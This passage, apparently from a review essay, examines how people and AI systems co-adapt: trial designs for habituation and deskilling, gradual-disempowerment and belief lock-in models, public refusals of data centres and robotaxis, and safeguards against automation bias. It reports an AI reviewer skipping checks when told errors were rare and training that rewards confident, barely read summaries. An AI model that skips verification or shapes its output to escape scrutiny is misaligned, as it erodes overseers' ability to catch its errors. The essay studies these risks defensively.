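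### What a longer trial would have to measure

Most of the experiments on wrong advice ended within a single session, so they show how people treat a tool that is new to them. Shaw and Nave's participants had seven puzzles, Morey and colleagues' had ten cases, and Beck and colleagues' had ten suggestions to check. With longer use, people might learn where the tool fails and check those cases more carefully. They might also come to expect it to be right, or lose the skill they need to check it. Errors were also far more common in the laboratory than they would be in a tool that a hospital would buy. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, which gave people many more chances to notice errors than a nurse would have with a tool that errs once in a hundred cases. One-session experiments could therefore either underestimate or overestimate how well people will reject bad advice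 after a few years of use.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials in which people made decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour would change as they used it. They propose that researchers estimate four effects. An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose that after a year, researchers compare the share of correct decisions in four groups of nurses:

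| History with the tool | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 80% |
| Have it today for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it all year | 84% |
| Had it all year until today | 74% |

The *immediate effect* is the tool's effect on someone who has never used it, here a gain of 8 points (88 − 80). The *habituation effect* is the difference between long-standing and first-time users, a loss of 4 points (84 − 88). Their sum is the *global effect* of having the tool all along instead of never, a gain of 4 points. The *skilling effect* compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, a loss of 6 points (74 − 80). An ordinary trial would measure only the gain of 4 points, so the hospital would not learn that half of the initial benefit had disappeared, or that its nurses would now do worse than before if the system went down.

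Some common trial designs can't separate these effects. Many trials switch the tool on for some of a person's decisions and off for others, so she has already been using the tool when she makes her unaided decisions. If using it has made her worse on her own, the comparison overstates the tool's benefit. In the example, such a trial might compare roughly 84 percent with 74 and report a benefit of 10 points instead of 4. The Polish figures may illustrate this. Detection was 28.4 percent before the tool arrived. Afterward, it was 25.3 percent with the tool and 22.4 percent without it, which would look like a benefit if the earlier figure were left out. Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues raised the possibility that earlier trials had overstated the value of AI for this reason, though this is hard to confirm without re-examining each trial.

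Wang and Baiocchi recommend a "stepped double wedge" design. Researchers randomly assign some people to have the tool throughout and others never to have it. A third group starts without the tool, and its members receive it at different times. A fourth starts with it, and its members lose it at different times. At any date, researchers can then compare new users, long-term users, former users and people who have never used the tool, all working under the same conditions. This would solve a problem with both colonoscopy studies, which had no group that went without AI throughout and so could not separate AI's effects from other changes over time.

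The design covers only the human side of co-adaptation, because it assumes that nobody retrains the algorithm during the trial. It also measures whether decisions turn out well overall, not whether people reject bad advice. Researchers could get closer to measuring that by comparing how often new and long-standing users followed the tool's advice when it was wrong. Wang and Baiocchi describe running the tool in the background even when people can't see its output, so researchers would know what it would have recommended in every case.

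The number of decisions this requires depends on the size of the decline. Researchers would need about 23 errors in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 40 percent of errors caught. If the tool errs once in a hundred decisions, that means about 2,300 decisions per group, and more if people differ a lot from one another. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take nearly 300 errors, or about 29,000 decisions, per group. A trial the size of the largest colonoscopy study could miss a decline that small.

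## Do individual changes add up to a loss of control over society?

Individual changes add up when they have a common cause. Otherwise, different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, so a society can stay in control even if many of its members get worse at catching an AI system's errors. Suppose 100 managers forecast demand for a product, and each is typically off by 10 units in a random direction. The average of their forecasts will be off by only about 1 unit. But if they all consult an AI that pushes every forecast up by 5 units, the average will be off by about 5, however many managers there are.

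There are two main accounts of how people could lose control this way. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that once institutions no longer need people, they will stop serving them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and AI can repeat each other's beliefs until evidence no longer corrects those beliefs.

### Institutions that need people

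Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have. People steer these systems on purpose when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. But people also have influence because none of these systems could run without human work and thought, and Kulveit and colleagues give this more weight. Its importance is easy to overlook because we have never seen these systems run without people.

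People earn money by working and decide what firms produce by spending it. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of American economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to more complex ones. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, there may be no complex work left for people to move to. Their wages would shrink, and firms would produce for whoever had the money instead. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that handed those decisions to AI.

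People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose they direct all 100 units of spending today, and later direct 200 units in an economy of 2,000. They could buy twice as much, but would direct only a tenth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

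States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They set up schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often answer to them less. The paper predicts that a state that lives on taxes from AI companies and polices its citizens with AI will behave similarly. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them. Norway does, however, still depend partly on taxing its citizens' work.

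Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without many human followers. AI already plays a large part in producing culture. Books written with AI assistance rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*. Their average quality was lower, but there were so many more books that readers probably gained overall.

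### Why institutions might fail to correct each other

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as correct failures. Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers with AI has a reason to do the same, and its profits give it more money to do it with.

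Attempts to solve one problem can also create another. If people lose their jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the immediate economic problem, but people's security would then depend entirely on the state continuing to treat them well, and the state would have less reason to do so because it would no longer need their taxes. Asking the state to protect culture from manipulation by AI would likewise give it more power over what people read and believe.

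Companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to hand more control to AI systems. Companies want lower costs, states want to keep up with their rivals, and some people want to keep their AI companions. Society could therefore lose control without any human or machine plotting it.

The argument makes a chain of failures plausible, but it doesn't show how likely one is, because influence can also run in a beneficial direction. Governments eventually restricted tobacco, for example, after medical evidence had built up and public opinion had turned. But the correction was very slow, and it relied on researchers, voters and officials whom the industry had not replaced.

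### Replacement or co-adaptation?

Much of this argument doesn't depend on co-adaptation. An AI could take its users' jobs, and with them their wages, even if it never learned from those users and their judgement stayed sound. The table separates the steps by their main cause.

| Step in the argument | Main driver |
|---|---|
| Wages fall, so people's spending directs less of the economy | Replacement of labour |
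| The state needs fewer taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Replacement of labour |
| Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over | Expected replacement, which then causes a loss of skill |
| Politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret laws they can't assess themselves | Human adaptation |
| People grow attached to AI companions and oppose limits on them | Human adaptation, stronger if the companions learn to please |
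| AI-made culture shapes people and enters the training data of later AI | Co-adaptation |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also starts its chart of gradual loss of control with the displacement of human labour. In the chart, widespread use of AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford basic needs. Experiments on deference provide little evidence about whether that will happen.

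Co-adaptation matters more for whether people would resist. Voters who had come to rely on an AI's summaries to understand the world might not recognise a bad policy, or might not object to it. Sharma and colleagues' rates of disempowering conversations can't settle whether this would happen, because they don't measure what a population comes to accept.

Kulveit and colleagues give one real case of the cultural loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and AI companies now usually train their public chatbots not to behave this way. Nobody planned the loop, and the correction seems to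 have worked, perhaps because Sydney was so easy to notice.

### How a group can get stuck on a false belief

Lock-in is a state in which a belief or value is so dominant that contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. Qiu and colleagues show mathematically how a group could reach this state even if everyone in it is honest and keeps observing the world.

Suppose 100 nurses each want to know how many minutes a painkiller takes to work. Each watches her own patients, for whom the time varies but is correct on average. The nurses don't talk to each other, but they all use the same AI. In every round, the AI collects each nurse's estimate and how confident she is in it, combines this information into one estimate and reports it back. Each nurse then combines the AI's estimate with her own observations.

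The clinician mistakenly treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, when it already includes her own earlier estimate. She counts her own patients again and becomes more confident than she should be. The AI then makes the same mistake with her estimate. It learns from her increased confidence as if she had seen more patients, though part of that confidence came from the AI's last report.

How far this goes depends on trust, which here means how much of another's claimed evidence one counts. If a nurse's trust in the AI is 0.1 and the AI claims the evidence of 50 patients, she counts it as 5. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person, λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, and N the number of members, including the AI. There are then N − 1 people, and the group settles on a false belief when

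(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which evidence is multiplied each time it goes around the loop. With 101 members, λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.1, suppose each nurse reports one patient's worth of evidence. The AI counts this as 100 × 0.05 = 5 patients, and each nurse then counts a tenth of that, or 0.5. The repeated evidence shrinks to 0.25 on the next loop, then 0.125, and so on, so each patient ends up counting about twice. The nurses are overconfident, but new patients keep moving their estimates toward the truth.

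If both kinds of trust are 0.2 instead, the AI counts 20 patients and each nurse counts 4. Each nurse's count grows to 16 on the next trip, then 64, and reaches about a million after ten trips. New patients arrive at a steady rate, so the echoed count, which quadruples on each trip, soon outweighs them. The nurses become certain of an estimate that depends almost entirely on the first few patients they saw.

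In this model, however, a belief counts as "false" if it never reaches the exact truth, even if it comes close. If one patient's reaction is typically 10 minutes away from the average, the average over 100 nurses' first patients will be off by about 1 minute, so the group would be stuck close to the right answer. Lock-in is more dangerous when the early beliefs share a bias, for example because every nurse learned the same wrong figure in training. It is also dangerous when the truth changes later, for example because the manufacturer alters the drug.

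The threshold looks easy to cross if the AI adds up everyone's evidence. With 101 members, trust just above 0.1 on each side is enough, and with a million users the figure would be about 0.001. If the AI instead averaged people's reports, counting all 100 nurses together as one, λ₁ would be 0.01 and the left side would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to count the AI's evidence at more than its claimed value. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. Nobody has measured either kind of trust for a real chatbot, so we don't know which side of the threshold we are on.

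The paper also acknowledges that the model omits forces that work against lock-in. People check facts, and AI systems acquire some abilities without learning them from people, for instance by training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Above the threshold, a steady supply of extra evidence would not be enough by itself to prevent lock-in, for the same reason that new patients are not. The evidence would also have to make people trust the AI less. If the nurses noticed that their patients kept contradicting the AI and lowered their trust from 0.2 to 0.04, the factor would fall from 4 to 0.8 and the echo would fade. In the basic model, the nurses' trust stays the same whatever they see. Oberman's model of the adviser has much the same omission.

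### Simulated agents and real users

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 agents with opinions on each of four questions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, such as whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which they took for an expert but which only summarised their own opinions. The agents started out divided. After 200 rounds, nearly all of their opinions were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on every question they ended up near one extreme or the other.

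AI agents may be a poor substitute for people in such a test, because they seem to follow the crowd more. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 2006 experiment called Music Lab. In the original, people chose among 48 unknown songs in separate online markets, 16 of which showed how often others had downloaded each song. Songs that got ahead early attracted more downloads. But in 15 of the 16 markets, later choices moved back toward the songs that people liked when they chose alone.

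Hashemi and colleagues had 13 language models recommend songs from their lyrics. When the agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices shifted from their independent ones by four to nine times as much, on average, as people's had, and later choices didn't reliably move back. More capable models were less affected, so Qiu and colleagues may have exaggerated lock-in by using a small model. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them rather than recommending songs from lyrics. If it holds, it gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues. Where AI agents take over choices that people used to make, a society could lose some of its ability to correct itself even if its people don't change.

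Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. To measure diversity, they compared pairs of concepts by the size of the smallest branch that contained both. Scores range from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated. They were most interested in the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

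Overall, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but don't think this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on such a date would suggest that the new version contributed to it. The diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three switches they could test. For the last GPT-3.5 update, though, the result depended on how they measured diversity, and one measure pointed upward.

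Finally, they followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for differences between people and over time. Estimated diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Six declines in independent tests would be unlikely by chance, but these all came from the same users, and one of the estimates was practically zero.

Even a clear decline would not show that people and AI had been reinforcing each other's beliefs. A new version of a chatbot may answer differently and so change what people type next, even if it wasn't trained on data from people influenced by an earlier version. People may also mention a narrower range of concepts without holding false beliefs or ignoring evidence. Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments,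 for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users. The bias that Glickman and Sharot found in the laboratory remains better evidence that AI can amplify a human error and pass it back to people.

### Mixed groups of people and AI

In some experiments, groups that include AI are more diverse than groups without it, so AI doesn't always make people more alike. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) had 879 people and the model GPT-4o rewrite a short story about a man named John who can't find his door key. Each writer occupied one of 25 positions in a grid, chose a story from a neighbouring position and passed on a new version. This continued for 25 rounds.

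Stories in the AI-only network were the most diverse at first but grew more alike, with many drifting toward cosmic themes. People on their own stayed close to John and his key. In the mixed network, diversity rose until it was the highest of the three. The researchers think that people preserved the thread of a story while AI added new material. But readers gave the mixed stories the lowest average rating for creativity, 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for people alone and 3.6 for AI alone.

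A larger follow-up from 2026, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, again found the most diversity in mixed networks. People in these networks also wrote more varied stories than people who saw only other people's work. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and AI also complement each other in an objectively scored word-guessing task.

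A useful idea from AI can persist among people after the AI is gone. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* describes an experiment in which only one person in 600 discovered a counterintuitive strategy alone. When the researchers added three AI agents that used the strategy to the first generation of players, people learned it, and it persisted through four later all-human generations.

The review also describes a study in which people separately invented a toy using a brick and a fan, some of them with ChatGPT's help. Of the ideas people had with ChatGPT, 94 percent overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Without ChatGPT, every idea was unique. In the story networks, by contrast, people and AI built on each other's work. Millions of people who each consult a chatbot in private are more like the toy inventors, and the nurses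 in Qiu and colleagues' model, than like the people in the story networks.

Opinions may behave differently from stories. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a similar grid to pass on statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. After eight rounds, opinions varied least in the mixed network, with a variance of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for people alone and an average of 0.36 for the AI model Grok alone. Statements rejecting the claim disappeared from the mixed network. But the researchers ran the human and mixed versions only once, with one question, and asked participants to write what the group would agree with. That instruction encourages agreement, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people would come to believe.

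These experiments are evidence against the idea that contact with AI inevitably makes people think alike. They can't rule out lock-in, because the AI never learned from the stories and each person took part only once. Diversity is also a poor measure of control. If the evidence shows that red meat is harmful, a group whose members stop denying it may agree more because they have learned something. A group could also write varied stories while having no say over its government.

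### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out how societies react. Jedlička points out that the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse. In reality, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

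Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology, perhaps before such AI exists. A warning about losing control could therefore help prevent that loss. The public's reaction need not be accurate to have political effects. If people blame AI for layoffs caused by bad management, their anger will have much the same effect as if AI had been responsible.

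Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China keeps tighter political control over it, so the same technology could lead to different outcomes. Within a country, some people might resent AI that seems to limit their freedom, while others grow attached to it and defend it. He thinks conflict between such groups is more likely than a smooth slide into dependence.

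This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default future, but it shows only that other paths exist, not how probable they are. Some of the history also supports the case for disempowerment. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and protests, but argue that these lose force once nobody needs the people taking part. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed scripts. Resistance may therefore work only if it comes early enough. Differences between countries may not last either, because a country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence could fall behind one that doesn't.

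Resistance also depends on people knowing they have lost something. A translator who loses her job to AI knows it and can join a union or vote for a party that promises to help. But a manager whose judgement has slowly moved toward an AI's recommendations may feel he is making better decisions than ever. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

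### Two public refusals

Local votes in November 2026 show that American institutions can still refuse AI projects. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. They sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

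On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It still gave more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

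In both cases, people overruled companies that had a great deal of money at stake. This is evidence against any claim that economic power already prevents the public from correcting course, and it fits Jedlička's expectation that people will organise. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that their argument is about a later period. Towns and states still depend on human voters, taxpayers and officials, so we should expect those people to have influence now.

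Refusing a machine can also be a mistake. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That figure isn't specific to freeways. A car that ignores a road closure is a good reason to step in, but a long freeway ban could lead to more injuries if driverless cars are safer there too. As in the algorithm aversion experiments, people who can reject a machine may do so at the wrong time.

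Both refusals concerned things that people could see. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and the highway patrol encountered the cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor's example, Cruise losing its licence, also concerned something visible. A town can vote down a data centre while its hospital, school and council rely more each year on AI that runs somewhere else. A comparable refusal of that reliance would be a hospital withdrawing a popular triage tool because its nurses had stopped catching the tool's errors, before any patient had come to obvious harm.

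## Which safeguards keep human correction effective?

Nobody has yet shown that any safeguard keeps people good at catching an AI system's errors over months of use. A few measures help within a single session, others make no measurable difference, and the law mostly protects people's right to refuse. This section covers safeguards that act on the people who check the AI's output and on their organisations, rather than those that restrain the AI system itself, such as influence caps, memory resets, drift budgets and changes to training.

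### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. The provider (the company that makes the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar control. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border control.

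None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed this whole part of the Act (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems (National Law Review) and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives a committee time to publish technical standards on how to comply. A separate duty to help staff understand the AI they work with already applies.

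Even once Article 14 applies, a right to override an AI system will do little to help people who have stopped noticing its errors. If the law required only an override button and a notice about automation bias, the fictional hospital's triage tool would comply in month 9, when Anna catches only a third of its errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will only display a notice about automation bias. They think the law should require measures that actually make the bias less likely, because Article 14 demands effective oversight. They also object that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of the bias, although the employer controls workload and staffing, which also affect it. The Act does require employers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

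A breach would be hard to prove, because wrongly accepting one piece of advice could be an ordinary mistake, and a bias shows only over a series of decisions. Providers might also overcorrect by building systems that express doubt about everything. Overseers would then become wary and reject sound advice, which would harm the employer and the people affected by the decisions.

Training doesn't fully protect people from AI errors either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those with error-free suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether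 the course helped.

### How overseeing weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user ends up approving requests she has hardly read. She also gets less practice at the task the agent is doing for her. If the developer counts her tired approvals as successes, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which get even less scrutiny. The paper draws on decades of research on automation, but it presents this feedback loop as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a real agent.

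Some of its remedies are for developers, who could have people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or require approval only for actions that need human judgement. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted work, and assign approval to people who don't benefit from it. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to combine several measures, because each interrupts the loop at a different place. Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work when the overseer's judgement has already declined, whereas a prompt to think critically depends on that judgement.

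### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a clinician rates a patient before seeing the tool's number, the number can't shape her first impression. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, measures of this kind reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer did. In five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. But *AI Watchdog* also reports that three measures meant to force people to think made no difference to bias when 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

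*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a version of this safeguard for writing, in which 398 people were asked to write an essay on the four-day working week. For one group, the chatbot would discuss the essay but write no text until they had stated a position and a reason for it. Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages, four of them flawed, without AI help. The group that had to think first spent longer on the essay than those with an ordinary chatbot, and said it took more effort, but they judged the passages faster, so the total time was about the same.

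People whose chatbot unlocked depending on what they wrote were no better at spotting flawed passages than people whose chatbot unlocked after the same delay whatever they wrote, although they classified the flaws better. The measure therefore saved checking time but did not help people catch more errors. This comparison is less secure than a fully randomised one because Su and colleagues recruited the second group later.

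Requiring people to decide before they see the AI's answer may work better when they have enough time than when they are rushed. Su and colleagues cite a study in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could harm their thinking when they had enough. A hospital that enforced the rule at all hours might slow triage most at busy times, when delays are most dangerous for patients.

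The rule also doesn't stop people from absorbing an AI's bias. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people always answered before they saw the network's answer, yet their first answers still shifted toward its bias. The researchers could measure this shift only because they had recorded the first answers. A hospital that also recorded its nurses' first answers could compare their judgement from month to month.

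### Warnings and second opinions

A general warning that the AI makes mistakes helped people in Vicente and Matute's experiments, but they still did worse than people working alone. A warning about the particular case can help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained a serious planted error in three of the cases. A comparison group saw only the advice. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of its advice for each case. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group (margin of error 1.4 to 13.9).

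Three other language models produced the traffic light, so they took over part of the checking from the doctor. That can be sensible, since different models can catch different mistakes. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) found surprisingly large differences in the errors that models catch in research papers. But it leaves open whether some kinds of error escape all of them, and a green light on such an error could make a doctor less careful than no light would. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together and on only a few cases, so their trial can't show which cue worked, or whether doctors would eventually look only at the light.

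A warning can also backfire if it understates the risk. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewer was an AI model whose instructions stated the cost of checking and of mistakes. When the instructions put the share of faulty drafts at 3 percent instead of the true 30 percent, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of cases. When they gave the true rate, it always checked, and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react less strongly, but the result is a reason not to reassure doctors with an accuracy score measured on easier cases than theirs.

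### Questions that make people reflect

Another approach is to interrupt people with a question after the AI has answered. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both and some did neither.

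People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered changes accepted it most often. But neither group differed from people who were asked no questions by more than chance could explain, and answering both sets of questions didn't help. In the paper's adjusted analysis, people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who were asked no questions, but the faulty tasks were also easier to judge than the sound ones, which contradicts the raw results. A reversed sign somewhere would explain this. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the trial is weak evidence for either kind of question.

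Users were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either alone, so a vendor that kept the highest-rated version would keep the longest questionnaire for no gain in accuracy. Ratings could also lead a vendor to drop a measure that worked, since Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier research the measures that most reduced overreliance often frustrated people. In some studies, forcing people to think made automation bias worse, according to *Who Does What?*.

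People could also check their own thinking when they use AI. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* suggests habits such as deciding in advance what role the AI should play, treating repeated rephrasing of the same question as a sign to stop, and making one independent check before any decision with serious consequences. These habits take little effort but are untested. The paper argues that people are usually unaware of their drift, so a fixed rule, such as always making the independent check, seems more promising than resolving to watch for drift.

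### Saving attention

Every question, warning and approval takes attention, and people who run short of it may ignore the AI altogether. In one study, radiologists in two of three departments stopped considering the AI's suggestions because weighing them took too much work. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) describe this case in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* and test a remedy, an AI that advises on only some decisions.

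Participants in one experiment made a series of personal finance decisions with advice from an AI and never learned whether they had been right. The advice was always appropriate, yet people who considered themselves experts accepted less of it as the experiment went on. This decline was smaller when the AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions, but people who felt less expert tended to accept less advice under that system. Since none of the advice was bad, the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would make confident users better at rejecting errors.

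Organisations also have to decide how much of a system's output people should check, and the system's accuracy is a poor guide. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both equally reliable, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

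### Practising without the AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI help, so that an organisation still has someone who understands the task well enough to check the machine. This exercises the skill directly, but there seems to be no trial of whether it keeps people good at catching an AI's errors.

Indirect evidence suggests that skill would help people correct AI errors but would not be enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

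At the fictional hospital, Anna would need only 80 extra minutes a month to rate 40 of her 400 patients without the tool, at five minutes each instead of three. Those patients would lose whatever benefit the tool brings, so the hospital should choose patients whose ratings a second nurse can check. The hospital would then have decisions that the tool had not influenced. The vendor could use them in retraining, which would weaken the feedback loop at another point, because the log would no longer consist only of reactions to the tool's suggestions.

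### An audit with planted errors

Asking people whether they are still paying attention won't reveal a decline. In a study that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

A better method is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Airports do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage, and Mitchell and colleagues propose the same for people who oversee AI. Suppose the hospital mixes 50 known errors with 950 recommendations that specialists have confirmed are sound, then repeats the audit six months later with new errors that are equally hard to catch.

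| | First audit | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Sound recommendations refused | 20 of 950 (2.1%) | 35 of 950 (3.7%) |
| All refusals | 60 | 60 |

The catch rate has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, and nurses now also refuse more good advice. A manager who counted only refusals would see 60 both times and conclude that nothing had changed.

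Refusals can also fall for a good reason, as Anna's partly did when her tool improved. A rise doesn't prove that people are more alert either. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts turned down more and more good advice. The audit avoids this confusion because the hospital knows how many errors there were. The hospital also has to count refusals of good advice, since a nurse who refused everything would catch all 50 errors.

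With 50 errors in each audit, a drop of 30 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could be between about 12 and 48 points. A drop from 40 catches to 35 could easily be due to chance. If ten nurses share the errors, each sees only five, which is too few to judge anyone individually, so the hospital should use the result to judge its arrangements.

The planted errors also have to be hard enough to spot. When *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* planted 100 errors in ten research papers, the first ones were so basic that AI reviewers caught them at once. Making harder ones sometimes meant deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. In triage, an equivalent would be a suggestion that looks reasonable only because a blood pressure reading is missing.

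Even realistic planted errors may make reviewers seem better at catching real ones than they are. *Counting the Bandages* warns of this and cites research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare. If the tool normally makes five errors in 1,000 recommendations, planting 50 makes errors about ten times as common and may make reviewers more alert. Spreading them over 10,000 recommendations would be more realistic, but the hospital would wait longer for the result.

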